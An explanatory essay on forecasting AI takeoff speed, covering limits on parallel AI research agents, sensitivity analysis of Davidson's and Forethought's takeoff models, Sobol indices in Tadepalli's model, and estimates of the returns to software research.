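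AI research has similar constraints. Many computations in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish, however many chips are available. Researchers also need to divide up tasks, learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. Trammell calls the tools that help with this "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. The tools available at any moment limit how many researchers can contribute, and adding more beyond that limit achieves nothing.

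Growth after full automation depends on how quickly the limit rises. If the limit keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research, a slower explosion happens. In Trammell's remaining case, the limit rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, so automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

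If the limit is already binding and each doubling of software multiplies the limit by 2^φ, then progress in the standard equation accelerates when φ × r, rather than r alone, is above 1. With r at 1.39, the limit would have to rise by more than 65% for each doubling of software for progress to accelerate.

Past growth rates are little help in estimating φ. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, so the limit would rarely have shown up in the data. Historical estimates of r could still rule out an explosion, since there is none in Trammell's model either if r is below 1. If r is above 1, the question stays open until somebody estimates φ.

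There are several replies, and some of the best are Trammell's own. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. This could raise the limit a great deal in one jump when machines take over, though it wouldn't remove it. AI may also improve research by routes other than numbers:

- Each AI researcher could develop better research taste, much faster than people do.
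- AI systems presumably won't leave to start rival companies, which some growth models suggest would help progress tremendously.
- Developers could make AI researchers think more differently from one another than people do. At present, copies of a model share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

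Research taste seems the most important of these because it directly eases part of the constraint. A researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer rounds of them, but taste doesn't shorten an individual training run.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a blunter reply to the worry that research is getting harder. It argues that only a strong assumption would make the effect of hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers on progress negligible. That is probably right, but Trammell also expects automation to accelerate research greatly. He doubts only that the acceleration must continue.

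### Experiments with growing teams of agents

Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on a well-defined research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers could see at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size, and by how much. Fixing the time matters because progress also slows as the easy ideas run out, and researchers could confuse the two effects in a longer experiment.

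Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, which ranged from writing fast code for chips to formal proofs, and scored the results automatically. When the agents worked independently, the best of 50 achieved 81–100% of the improvement that the best of 100 achieved. When the agents worked as one team with a shared forum, teams of 100 performed worse than teams of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried teams that large.

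Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8–30% on those four tasks, and across all 12 tasks they scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 independent agents. Teams did worse when a manager assigned the work. The limit therefore depends heavily on how the agents are organised, as one would expect from Trammell's argument.

Wang and colleagues also explain why independent agents add so little. If scores follow a bell curve, the advantage of the best of N agents over an average one grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N. Going from 100 agents to a million about doubles that advantage. No fixed value of λ above zero gives growth this slow at every scale. So if research consisted only of picking the best of many separate attempts, the standard equation would have the wrong form even without a hard limit.

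Larger teams can still help on some work. In *Agensh* (2026), up to 1,024 cooperating agents had six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 reached 55%. Each doubling of the team added an average of about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents, and 1.4 after that. But *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four parallel agents did no better than one at improving the training of a small language model, a task much closer to AI research.

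These results show that the limit is real for today's agents on short tasks with automatic scoring. They don't show how quickly it rises as AI improves, and that rate determines which of Trammell's cases holds. Estimating it would require running the same experiment with successive generations of models and coordination tools, and fitting a curve that doesn't assume a maximum. *AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for how AI research agents perform with different numbers of subagents and hours, but the formula assumes diminishing returns and a maximum score, so even a perfect fit wouldn't be evidence that a maximum exists.

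### Putting the missing factor into a rival's model

Researchers can test whether a missing factor is a crux by adding it to the other side's model, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the forecast changes. Both sides need to agree on the question first. They also need a plausible range for the new factor, because almost any factor can change a forecast if its value is extreme enough.

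In Chan and colleagues' example, software first doubles in 4.5 months. Solving the example's equation with each factor added gives the following results.

| Added factor | Time for nine doublings | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 17 months |
| Better software reaches AI researchers after three months | 25 months | About 38 months |
| No doubling can take less than one month | 18 months | Never (4.5 times at most) |
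| No doubling can take less than three months | 29 months | Never (1.5 times at most) |
| Limit on useful researchers rises 80% per doubling | 26 months | 35 months |
| Limit on useful researchers rises 65% per doubling | 41 months | Never (no acceleration) |

The row with a three-month delay assumes that software was already improving at its initial rate before automation. The last two rows assume that the limit on researchers binds from the start. If automation raises that limit in one large jump, as Trammell thinks it could, the slowdown would begin later.

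A minimum doubling time of one month barely affects when software becomes about 500 times better, but it rules out a tenfold speed-up. A minimum of two weeks would change neither result, because the ninth doubling takes slightly longer than two weeks even without a minimum. So two people who disagree about the minimum should first check whether either expects it to be above two weeks. If so, their disagreement affects how fast they expect progress to get, though they may still agree fairly closely about when software will reach a given level.

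Some additions to a model don't change whether a singularity occurs. Li and colleagues also replace smooth progress in Chan and colleagues' model with separate ideas that arrive at random times. A singularity still occurs if and only if r is above 1. The randomness makes its date uncertain, and this uncertainty stays a constant proportion of the time remaining as the date approaches.

The test only covers factors that somebody has thought to add, and the others are hard to discover by observing progress. Suppose monthly growth rates rise from 10% to 20% and then 30%. They could be approaching a singularity, but Ord points out that they could also keep rising in equal steps forever without producing one. We can't tell which will happen from measurements over any finite period unless we already know the form of the equation.

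Even telling acceleration from steady exponential growth takes time. Li and colleagues calculate how many ideas an ideal observer would need to see, assuming the observer knows the initial rate and how much it should rise with each idea. If every idea improves software by 1%, their formula gives about 130 ideas at a 5% error rate. In their version of the example, these ideas would take six or seven months to arrive, and the singularity would come at about 17 months. Real observers would need longer because they see papers and model releases, not every idea.

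Generation time is easier to observe. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it, especially for pretraining and the later stage in which models learn from problems with checkable answers. Repeated reports would show whether generation time is getting shorter and whether it has started to approach a minimum.

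## Finding which inputs drive a model's answer

Forecasters who agree on a model's equations can still disagree about the values of a dozen inputs, and measuring all of them well would take years. Sensitivity analysis helps them choose which to measure first. A modeller changes the inputs and sees how much the output changes. Different methods of doing this can rank the same inputs differently.

### Swapping inputs between two camps

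The simplest method is to swap input values between models. Suppose two camps both use the standard equation, assume that AI does all the research, and set λ to 1. Camp X thinks the returns to software research, r, are 1.2 and the first doubling of software will take one month. Camp Y thinks r is 0.8 and the first doubling will take four months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 89% as long for X and 119% as long for Y. The table shows how long ten doublings take with each combination of r and first doubling time.

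| | First doubling takes 1 month | First doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | 6 months (camp X) | 25 months |
| r = 0.8 | 25 months | 98 months (camp Y) |

Y's takeoff is about 16 times as long as X's. Replacing X's r with Y's makes X's takeoff 3.9 times as long, and replacing its first doubling with Y's makes it 4 times as long. Since 3.9 × 4 is about 16, each input accounts for about half of the gap on a log scale. Measuring the gap in months would be confusing because the effect of r would depend on which model you start from. Replacing X's r with Y's adds 18 months, but replacing Y's r with X's removes 73.

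Suppose both camps learn that software can double only five more times. X would then expect to reach that ceiling in 4 months and Y in 29. The first doubling still makes a fourfold difference, but r now makes only a 1.8-fold difference, because its effect builds up with every doubling and there are fewer doublings. As a result, r explains only about 30% of the gap, even though the camps disagree about it as much as before.

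The ranking also depends on the question. Without a ceiling, software reaches infinity after about nine months with X's numbers and never does with Y's. Suppose the question is whether software will reach infinity within a year. If X adopts either of Y's numbers, the answer changes from yes to no, because software never reaches infinity with Y's r and takes 37 months with Y's first doubling. If Y adopts either of X's numbers, the answer is still no. X would therefore conclude that each input is decisive, while Y would conclude that neither matters. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Camps should therefore try each swap from both sides and, if they disagree about more than two inputs, try the swaps in different orders.

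### Changing one input at a time

Often nobody has proposed a full set of alternative numbers. Modellers then usually vary one input at a time, from a low value to a high one, and hold the rest at their best guesses. Davidson did this in the 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, using a model with many more inputs than the standard equation. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three production functions at the model's core, for goods and services, chip research and software research. People, equipment and AI all contribute to each, and AI takes over more tasks as it improves.

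The length of takeoff in this model is roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more training compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them, with better algorithms counted as extra compute. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, but he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. A rough calculation with human investment alone gives a takeoff of eight years. Simulating that investment in more detail raises it to 12 years, and letting AI do a growing share of the research and production cuts it to five.

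Davidson moved each input from its "conservative" value, which makes takeoff slower, to its "aggressive" one. These inputs had the most effect on takeoff speed, in order:

1. The compute needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.
2. The distance from 20% of tasks to all of them.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, which is λ in the standard equation.
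4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy.
6. How much the tasks left to people hold back research.
7. How far longer thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

The difficulty of AGI ranks first among the inputs, even though takeoff starts only when AI can do 20% of tasks. There are two reasons for this. First, the distance from 20% to 100% can't be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI. Second, if AGI is easy, companies will still be using a small share of the world's chips for their largest training runs when takeoff begins, and they can raise that share quickly. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

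The returns to software research (r) rank only fourth, probably because this takeoff ends when AI can do everything. People still do much of the research during most of the takeoff, so the software feedback loop is not yet at full strength. r is likely to matter more in forecasts of what happens after full automation.

A reviewer of Davidson's report objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that testing one input while holding the others at their default values can mislead, because the input may matter much more when the others take different values. The reviewer wanted the effect of each input, and of each pair of inputs, averaged over all plausible values of the others. Epoch AI, which programmed the model, also criticizes this test in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, calling it "superficial".

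The reviewer also asked for the correlation between each input and the result across all the simulations. Unlike a test that varies one input and holds the others fixed, this correlation reflects the fact that inputs can move together. For example, if AGI takes little compute to train, the distance from 20% to 100% is probably small too, so evidence about one is also evidence about the other.

Default values can also hide an input. The reviewer pointed out that the model's default settings switched off the option of trading thinking time for training, although the results were very sensitive to it. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, switching it on brings AGI forward by about five years.

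### An assumption hidden in the code

Some of a model's assumptions are not on its list of inputs. Suppose AGI needs a thousand times more training compute than Davidson guessed, but the first 20% of tasks need no more than before. In Davidson's model, this delays the later stages of automation, but it also brings forward the date at which AI can do 6% of tasks by about two and a half years, though one would expect the early stages not to change. The date matters because investors in the model "wake up" at that point and start spending much more.

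A critic traced this odd result to a few lines of code that use the distance from 20% to 100% automation to set the requirements for every level, including those below 20%. With Davidson's best guesses, AI needs 10^32 training operations to do 20% of tasks and about 10^30.6 to do 5%. If the distance becomes a thousand times larger and the 20% requirement stays the same, the 5% requirement falls to 10^29.5. Raising the requirement for the hardest tasks therefore means that the easiest ones need about 12 times less training.

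The critic rewrote these lines so that the levels below 20% no longer depended on the distance above it. The early milestones then stayed where they were, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of about 8.6. Davidson defended the original by arguing that if tasks are spread out above 20%, they are probably more spread out below it too. That is a reasonable but disputable empirical claim, and changing the listed inputs one at a time would not have revealed it.

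The critic also challenged one of the report's main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner. The model gives this result when only the distance changes, because a wider distance puts useful AI within reach earlier, and that AI then speeds up research. But whatever slows takeoff in reality may change several inputs at once. For instance, if companies find it hard to fit AI into more demanding work, the tasks left to people may also hold back research more. When the critic widened the distance, strengthened that bottleneck and removed the option of trading thinking time for training, takeoff became slower and AGI arrived later.

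### Drawing all the inputs at random

Monte Carlo simulation lets every input vary at once. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution, then runs the model thousands of times, drawing a new random value for each input on every run. The results form a distribution instead of a single answer.

Davidson drew 10,000 sets of inputs for the Open Philanthropy report and made some of the inputs correlated. For example, if spending on software research grew quickly in a draw, spending on chip research tended to as well. Davidson also replaced draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, since in 2023 it clearly couldn't. This lowered the median distance from 10,000 times as much compute to about 2,000 times.

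The median takeoff was 2.9 years, although the best guesses alone had given about five. So using the most plausible value for every input doesn't necessarily give the middle of the distribution. About a year of the difference comes from the smaller distance, and about another year comes from allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. *Monte Carlo analysis*, on the model's website, gives a higher average of 5.1 years, because a few draws have very long takeoffs. Another page of the same website gives a median of 3.6 years, so these figures aren't precise to a tenth of a year.

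The middle 80% of the simulation's draws ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years, but Davidson's own range was wider, from 0.3 to 20 years. The low end allowed for a sudden jump in AI progress, and the high end for delays in developing and deploying AI that the model leaves out.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts where the 2023 model stops. Its simulation begins with AI that can do all AI research and holds the stock of chips fixed. Three inputs matter most:

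- The initial speed-up. Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- The returns to software research. They start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the ceiling on software efficiency. Software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The ceiling affects progress long before software reaches it. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling, reaching zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows for the other five sixths. If r starts at 3.6, it stays above 1 for nearly three quarters of the doublings. Forethought says this rule may be too aggressive or too conservative.

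The simulation gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress means AI's recent yearly gain from better software and more compute combined. Forethought attributes half of that gain to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires as much software improvement as usually happens in six years.

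Ten years of progress in one year requires two lucky conditions at once. The ceiling on software has to be more than about ten orders of magnitude away, and the returns to research have to stay high until software is close to that ceiling. Varying one input at a time while the others stay at their middle values could easily miss this combination.

### Precise outputs from guessed inputs

Forethought warns against treating percentages from thousands of simulations as measurements. It calls its model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and lists "garbage in, garbage out" among the model's limitations. Some of the outputs follow quite directly from the guessed inputs.

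Forethought gives about a 60% chance that progress will at first accelerate after full automation. This number can be calculated from the distribution assumed for r, without running the simulation. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and the simulation draws r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives equal probability to equal ratios. On that scale, 58% of the range lies above 1. If both ends of the range were a quarter lower, at 0.3 and 2.7, the chance would be 45%.

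The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin as well. One source is a survey of five AI researchers, whose average estimate (a geometric mean) was that full automation would make AI progress five times as fast. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the average was 14 times, so the way the question was asked changed the answer by nearly a factor of three.

Forethought concludes that progress over a full year won't be 30 times as fast as today without a major change of paradigm. This follows almost entirely from the range it chose for the ceiling. The top of that range is 16 orders of magnitude, or 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year, so no draw could contain 30 years of progress. The conclusion may well be right, but it is only as well supported as the figure of 16, and Forethought says its estimate of the ceiling involves "a fair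 amount of guesswork".

More draws can't fix these problems. They reduce the random error in the output, which was already small, but don't change the input ranges or the equations. Every draw uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research labour and experiment compute, so more draws wouldn't show what happens if the elasticity is lower.

### A model that needs two kinds of progress

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain a model's answer is, but not which inputs cause the uncertainty. Tadepalli then measures how much each input contributes, using a model with only six inputs and a yes-or-no output for whether a software intelligence explosion occurs when chips and human researchers are fixed.

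An explosion in this model requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability, because research tasks complement one another. If AI only becomes more efficient, it gets through its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that only people can do then limit the speed of research. If AI only becomes more capable, the same chips have to cover more tasks, which leaves less AI labour for each.

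The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency (the work AI does with a given amount of compute) divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. In natural logarithms, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and about 46% of that growth came from better software. Tadepalli then estimates how much research work consists of longer tasks. In METR's set of tasks, the amount of work falls with task length fast enough that each doubling of the time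 horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

That 60% figure is shaky because it comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If the fit includes all 27 tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates about 30% of the remaining work. METR's tasks also differ from real research because they have a clear scope and are scored automatically.

The last input is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. No direct estimate exists, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, from a model of the wider economy. With these values, the capability returns are 3.45.

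Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs. The efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of draws and the capability returns in 85%. An explosion requires both to be above 1, which happened in 49% of draws. Only the efficiency returns fell short in 37%, only the capability returns in 7%, and both in the other 7%. The efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws, a result Tadepalli considers more robust than the 49%.

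Testing one input at a time would have missed the risk that capability returns fall below 1. They stay above 1 if any single input moves to the unfavourable end of its range while the others keep their central values. They fall to about 1.4 if growth in the time horizon automates work at the slower rate, or if tasks can't substitute for one another at all, but to 0.5 if both are true.

### Dividing up the uncertainty

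A Sobol index measures how much of the variance in a model's output would disappear, on average, if we learned one input exactly. For a yes-or-no output with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p), which is largest when yes and no are equally likely and zero when the answer is certain.

For example, suppose an explosion occurs only if two fair coins both land heads. Its probability is 1/4, so the variance is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, there will be no explosion and the variance is zero. If it lands heads, the probability of an explosion is 1/2 and the variance is 1/4. The average variance after seeing the first coin is therefore 1/8, which is a third less than at the start, so that coin's index is 1/3. The second coin's index is also 1/3. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the coins, and it disappears only once we have seen both.

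These are the inputs and indices in Tadepalli's model. Growth rates are in natural logarithms per year, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year.

| Input | Central value | Range | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 0.45 |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 0.11 |
| How quickly work thins out at longer task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 0.02 |
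| Elasticity of substitution between research tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 0.02 |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.01 |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0.00 |

Efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the variance, and the other five inputs together account for 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs. So even perfect data on efficiency growth would leave more than half of the uncertainty unresolved. For instance, capability could still fall short in the draws with the fastest efficiency growth.

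A low index doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant. If an explosion occurred exactly when the two coins matched, seeing one coin wouldn't help us predict it, so both indices would be zero, even though the two coins together would determine the outcome.

Each index also applies only to the question it was calculated for. The elasticity of substitution between tasks accounts for about half of the variance in the logarithm of the capability returns, more than any other input. But its index for whether an explosion occurs is only 0.02, because the capability returns are usually above 1. If better data showed that efficiency was growing very fast, most of the remaining uncertainty would be about capability, and this elasticity would matter more.

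### Why 49% is not a probability

The 49% is the share of draws that end in an explosion, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability of one. The draws come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share.

The most important choice is how to combine four estimates of efficiency growth (1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 a year). The first comes from the falling price of running AI models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Tadepalli gives it half the weight because it comes closest to measuring the right thing, and splits the other half equally among the rest, which produces the central value of 0.92. An explosion would occur in about 64% of draws using only the price estimate and its margin of error, and in practically none using only the lowest estimate.

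The range around 0.92, from 0.42 to 2.02, is probably too narrow. Tadepalli sets its width by averaging the four estimates' margins of error, which ignores how far apart the estimates are. As a result, the range excludes one of the four, 0.09. That estimate counts only improvements that help small and large training runs equally, so there are good reasons to give it little weight, but the simulation assigns it almost no probability.

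The ranking of inputs also depends on their ranges. If the range for efficiency growth were half as wide on a log scale, from 0.62 to 1.36, its Sobol index would fall from 0.45 to about 0.25. The growth of research staff would then rank first, with an index of about 0.28, even though its own range and the equations had not changed. So the index is a guide to what to measure next, and it should change as the measurements come in.

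One modeller's uncertainty is also different from a disagreement between two modellers. Suppose camp X is sure that r lies between 1.1 and 1.3, and camp Y is sure that it lies between 0.7 and 0.9. In the standard equation, progress speeds up in all of X's simulations and in none of Y's. Neither camp is uncertain about whether progress speeds up, so no Sobol index would point to r, even though they disagree only about r. Swapping their values of r would reveal this.

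### Inputs that a model leaves out

A sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs that are in the model. Tadepalli's model leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing research directions, except as a gain in efficiency. It also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't show what would happen after full automation.

The most serious omission is experiment compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The model has no parameter for how well research labour can replace experiments, so no index can be calculated for it. The 0.02 in the table is for substitution between tasks, so it doesn't show that compute bottlenecks hardly matter.

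Experiment compute does affect the range for research staff. The upper end of that range, 1.15, comes from a calculation that counts experiment compute as part of research effort, which raises the estimated growth of past effort. With that value and the central estimate of efficiency growth, the efficiency returns are 0.80 and there is no explosion. But this changes only the estimate of how much past research achieved per unit of effort. If the stock of chips stopped growing, a shortage of experiments could also hold back future research, and none of the 200,000 draws includes that effect.

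## Measuring the returns to software research

Most published estimates of r, the returns to software research, come from dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Their central values range from about 0.8 to 3.5, on both sides of the threshold of 1. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count. It is harder to tell whether any estimate based on past research applies to research done by AI on a fixed stock of chips.

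### Dividing one growth rate by another

While people do the research, two things change the growth rate of software in the standard equation. One per cent more research effort raises it by λ per cent, and one per cent better software lowers it by β per cent, because the easy ideas have gone. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates for years, these effects must have cancelled out. So λ times the growth of research effort equals β times the growth of software, and

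r = λ/β = growth of software ÷ growth of research effort

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for computer vision. The compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022, so efficiency grew by 0.92 a year in natural logarithms. The number of authors publishing in the field grew by about 0.64 a year on the same scale. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 1.45.

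Strictly, r refers to cumulative research effort. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains that technology builds on all the work done so far, so doubling the workforce overnight wouldn't double cumulative effort. But if annual effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so annual figures are enough to estimate r.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives the wrong r if growth isn't steady. Suppose effort triples every year while the annual growth in efficiency rises from 3-fold to 3.5-fold over one year. Dividing the average rates gives an r of 1.07, but solving the equation gives 1.2 if λ is 1 and 1.4 if λ is 0.5. If progress is slowing down, the division overstates r instead.

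Computer chess shows how large the error can be. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of playing strength from 2013 to 2024 and the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the whole equation to the data gave an r of 0.83, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. At those values, extra testing raised the growth rate by about 9% a year while increasing difficulty lowered it by 26%, so progress was far from steady.

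The division also produces a number whether or not the effort caused the progress. Using data on the whole US economy, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The chess data do show an effect, but the input there is computerised testing rather than researchers.

For most other fields, researchers have only an average rate of progress over a decade or two. Erdil and colleagues started from a very wide range for r, from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that single rate. This narrowed the range for computer vision to 0.82–2.42, but one observation isn't enough to test whether the equation fits or to separate λ from β. The central estimate of λ for computer vision is 1.41, with a range from 0.29 to 6.02, so even if the estimate of r is right, we can infer little from these data about how fast a takeoff would be.

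Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the method to language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. They also tried a measure that combines staff and compute at OpenAI since November 2022. They put efficiency growth at 1.1 a year, staff growth at 0.85 and compute growth at 1.3, and gave compute two thirds of the weight. This gives research effort growth of 1.15 a year and an r of 0.96, about half the r they get from counting papers.

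| Work | What it compares | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess efficiency and tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| | Computer vision efficiency and authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| | Solvers for logic puzzles and authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| | Linear programming (a method of optimisation) and authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
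| Eth and Davidson | Progress and inputs in several software fields | None | 1–4 |
| Forethought's simulation | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision efficiency and papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| | Language model efficiency and papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| | Language model efficiency, and staff and compute at OpenAI | 0.96 | None |
| Tadepalli | Several efficiency measures and AI company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

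The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate cover 95% of the probability, and those for the other fields and for papers cover 90%. Forethought set its range at a factor of three either side of its central guess. The estimates are far from independent, because at least four of the five works use the same trend in computer vision. Tadepalli's estimate uses it as only one of four efficiency measures.

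### How fast efficiency grows

If research effort grows threefold a year, the estimate of threefold efficiency growth, which covers only pretraining, gives an r of 1.0. The 3.5-fold and tenfold estimates, which cover all stages of development, give 1.1 and 2.1 respectively.

Estimates of r depend even on the choice of benchmark for pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, which gives an r of 0.85. They add that this measure leaves out how well models do on actual tasks.

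The estimates for all stages of development are harder to check, because companies change their training methods, their data and the way models use thinking time all at once. Tadepalli uses an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that algorithmic progress is about 3.6-fold a year. Its 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so it is compatible with both 3.5-fold and 10-fold. Ho and Whitfill also suspect that progress sped up when companies began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, an average over the last decade is a poor guide to the present rate.

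Most of these figures describe training rather than inference. Tadepalli's preferred estimate, by Gundlach and others, comes from the price of running openly available models that achieve a fixed score. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, that price fell 3.2-fold a year (90% range: 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold). With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, the uncertainty in that estimate alone means r could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.2.

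Unadjusted prices fall much faster, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task and the score. Putting them in the numerator would be a mistake, because prices also depend on hardware and profit margins, and companies can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it. By one estimate, using 10 to 100 times as much training compute reduces the compute needed to run a model by about 90%. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep increasing its training compute this way.

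Training and inference efficiency seem to have improved at similar rates, about threefold a year, so the choice between them explains less of the disagreement than the gap between 3.5 and 10 does. But the inference figure comes from a few models released between April 2024 and November 2025, while the main training estimate covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023.

### How fast research effort grows

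Tadepalli counts only staff at leading AI companies, while Ho and Whitfill's second measure adds compute for experiments. The table shows r for different combinations of efficiency growth and research effort growth.

| Efficiency growth per year | Staff only (2.4-fold) | Cunningham and colleagues' estimate (3-fold) | Staff and compute (3.2-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
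| 3.5-fold | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Counting only staff raises the estimate of r by about a third, because it attributes to people progress that extra experiments helped produce. This method can be reasonable for describing the past, but it overestimates r for a future in which the number of chips stays fixed.

A bigger uncertainty is whose staff to count. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. If efficiency triples each year, that growth rate implies an r above 5. Nobody proposes this as the best estimate, but leading companies do use ideas from elsewhere. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a neural network and came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than those of companies, so including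 them would raise r.

They also give the counterargument that ideas from outside the companies may be much less useful, because nobody has shown that the ideas work at the scale of the largest models. Companies would then have to do most of the relevant research themselves, so counting only their effort would be about right.

The two growth rates should at least cover the same period. Tadepalli's staff figures start in late 2022, while the preferred efficiency estimate starts in April 2024. If staff growth changed between those dates, the ratio compares efficiency gains with a staff growth rate that doesn't match them.

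### From past returns to automated research

An accurate historical r would still be based on research done by people who had more chips to work with every year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought tries to correct for this by making five adjustments to a starting value of 1.4, which comes from computer vision.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
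| × 2 | Better training makes AI researchers more capable, as well as allowing more copies | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | The starting figure omits gains made after pretraining | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Returns fall as software approaches its ceiling | 1.2 |

The final 1.2 is the product of several rough guesses, and changing any of the larger ones can push it below 1.

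**Smarter researchers.** The doubling for capability is a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With the other adjustments unchanged, the final r is 1.0 with the lower factor and 1.5 with the higher one. Ho and Whitfill say there is very little data on how intelligence translates into research output. The returns could be extremely high. But Ho and Whitfill also point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so r would be lower if output were measured by intelligence.

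Forethought reduces r by only a quarter to account for the loss of compute growth. It argues that the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies haven't been able to do more of these experiments than before, and they lose less when compute stops growing.

Ho and Whitfill reduce r by much more. They estimate from OpenAI's 2024 spending that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort. If only the remaining third can grow, r falls by two thirds, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research labour and experiment compute. All of their estimates then fall below 1, even the one for language models, which drops from 1.89 to 0.63.

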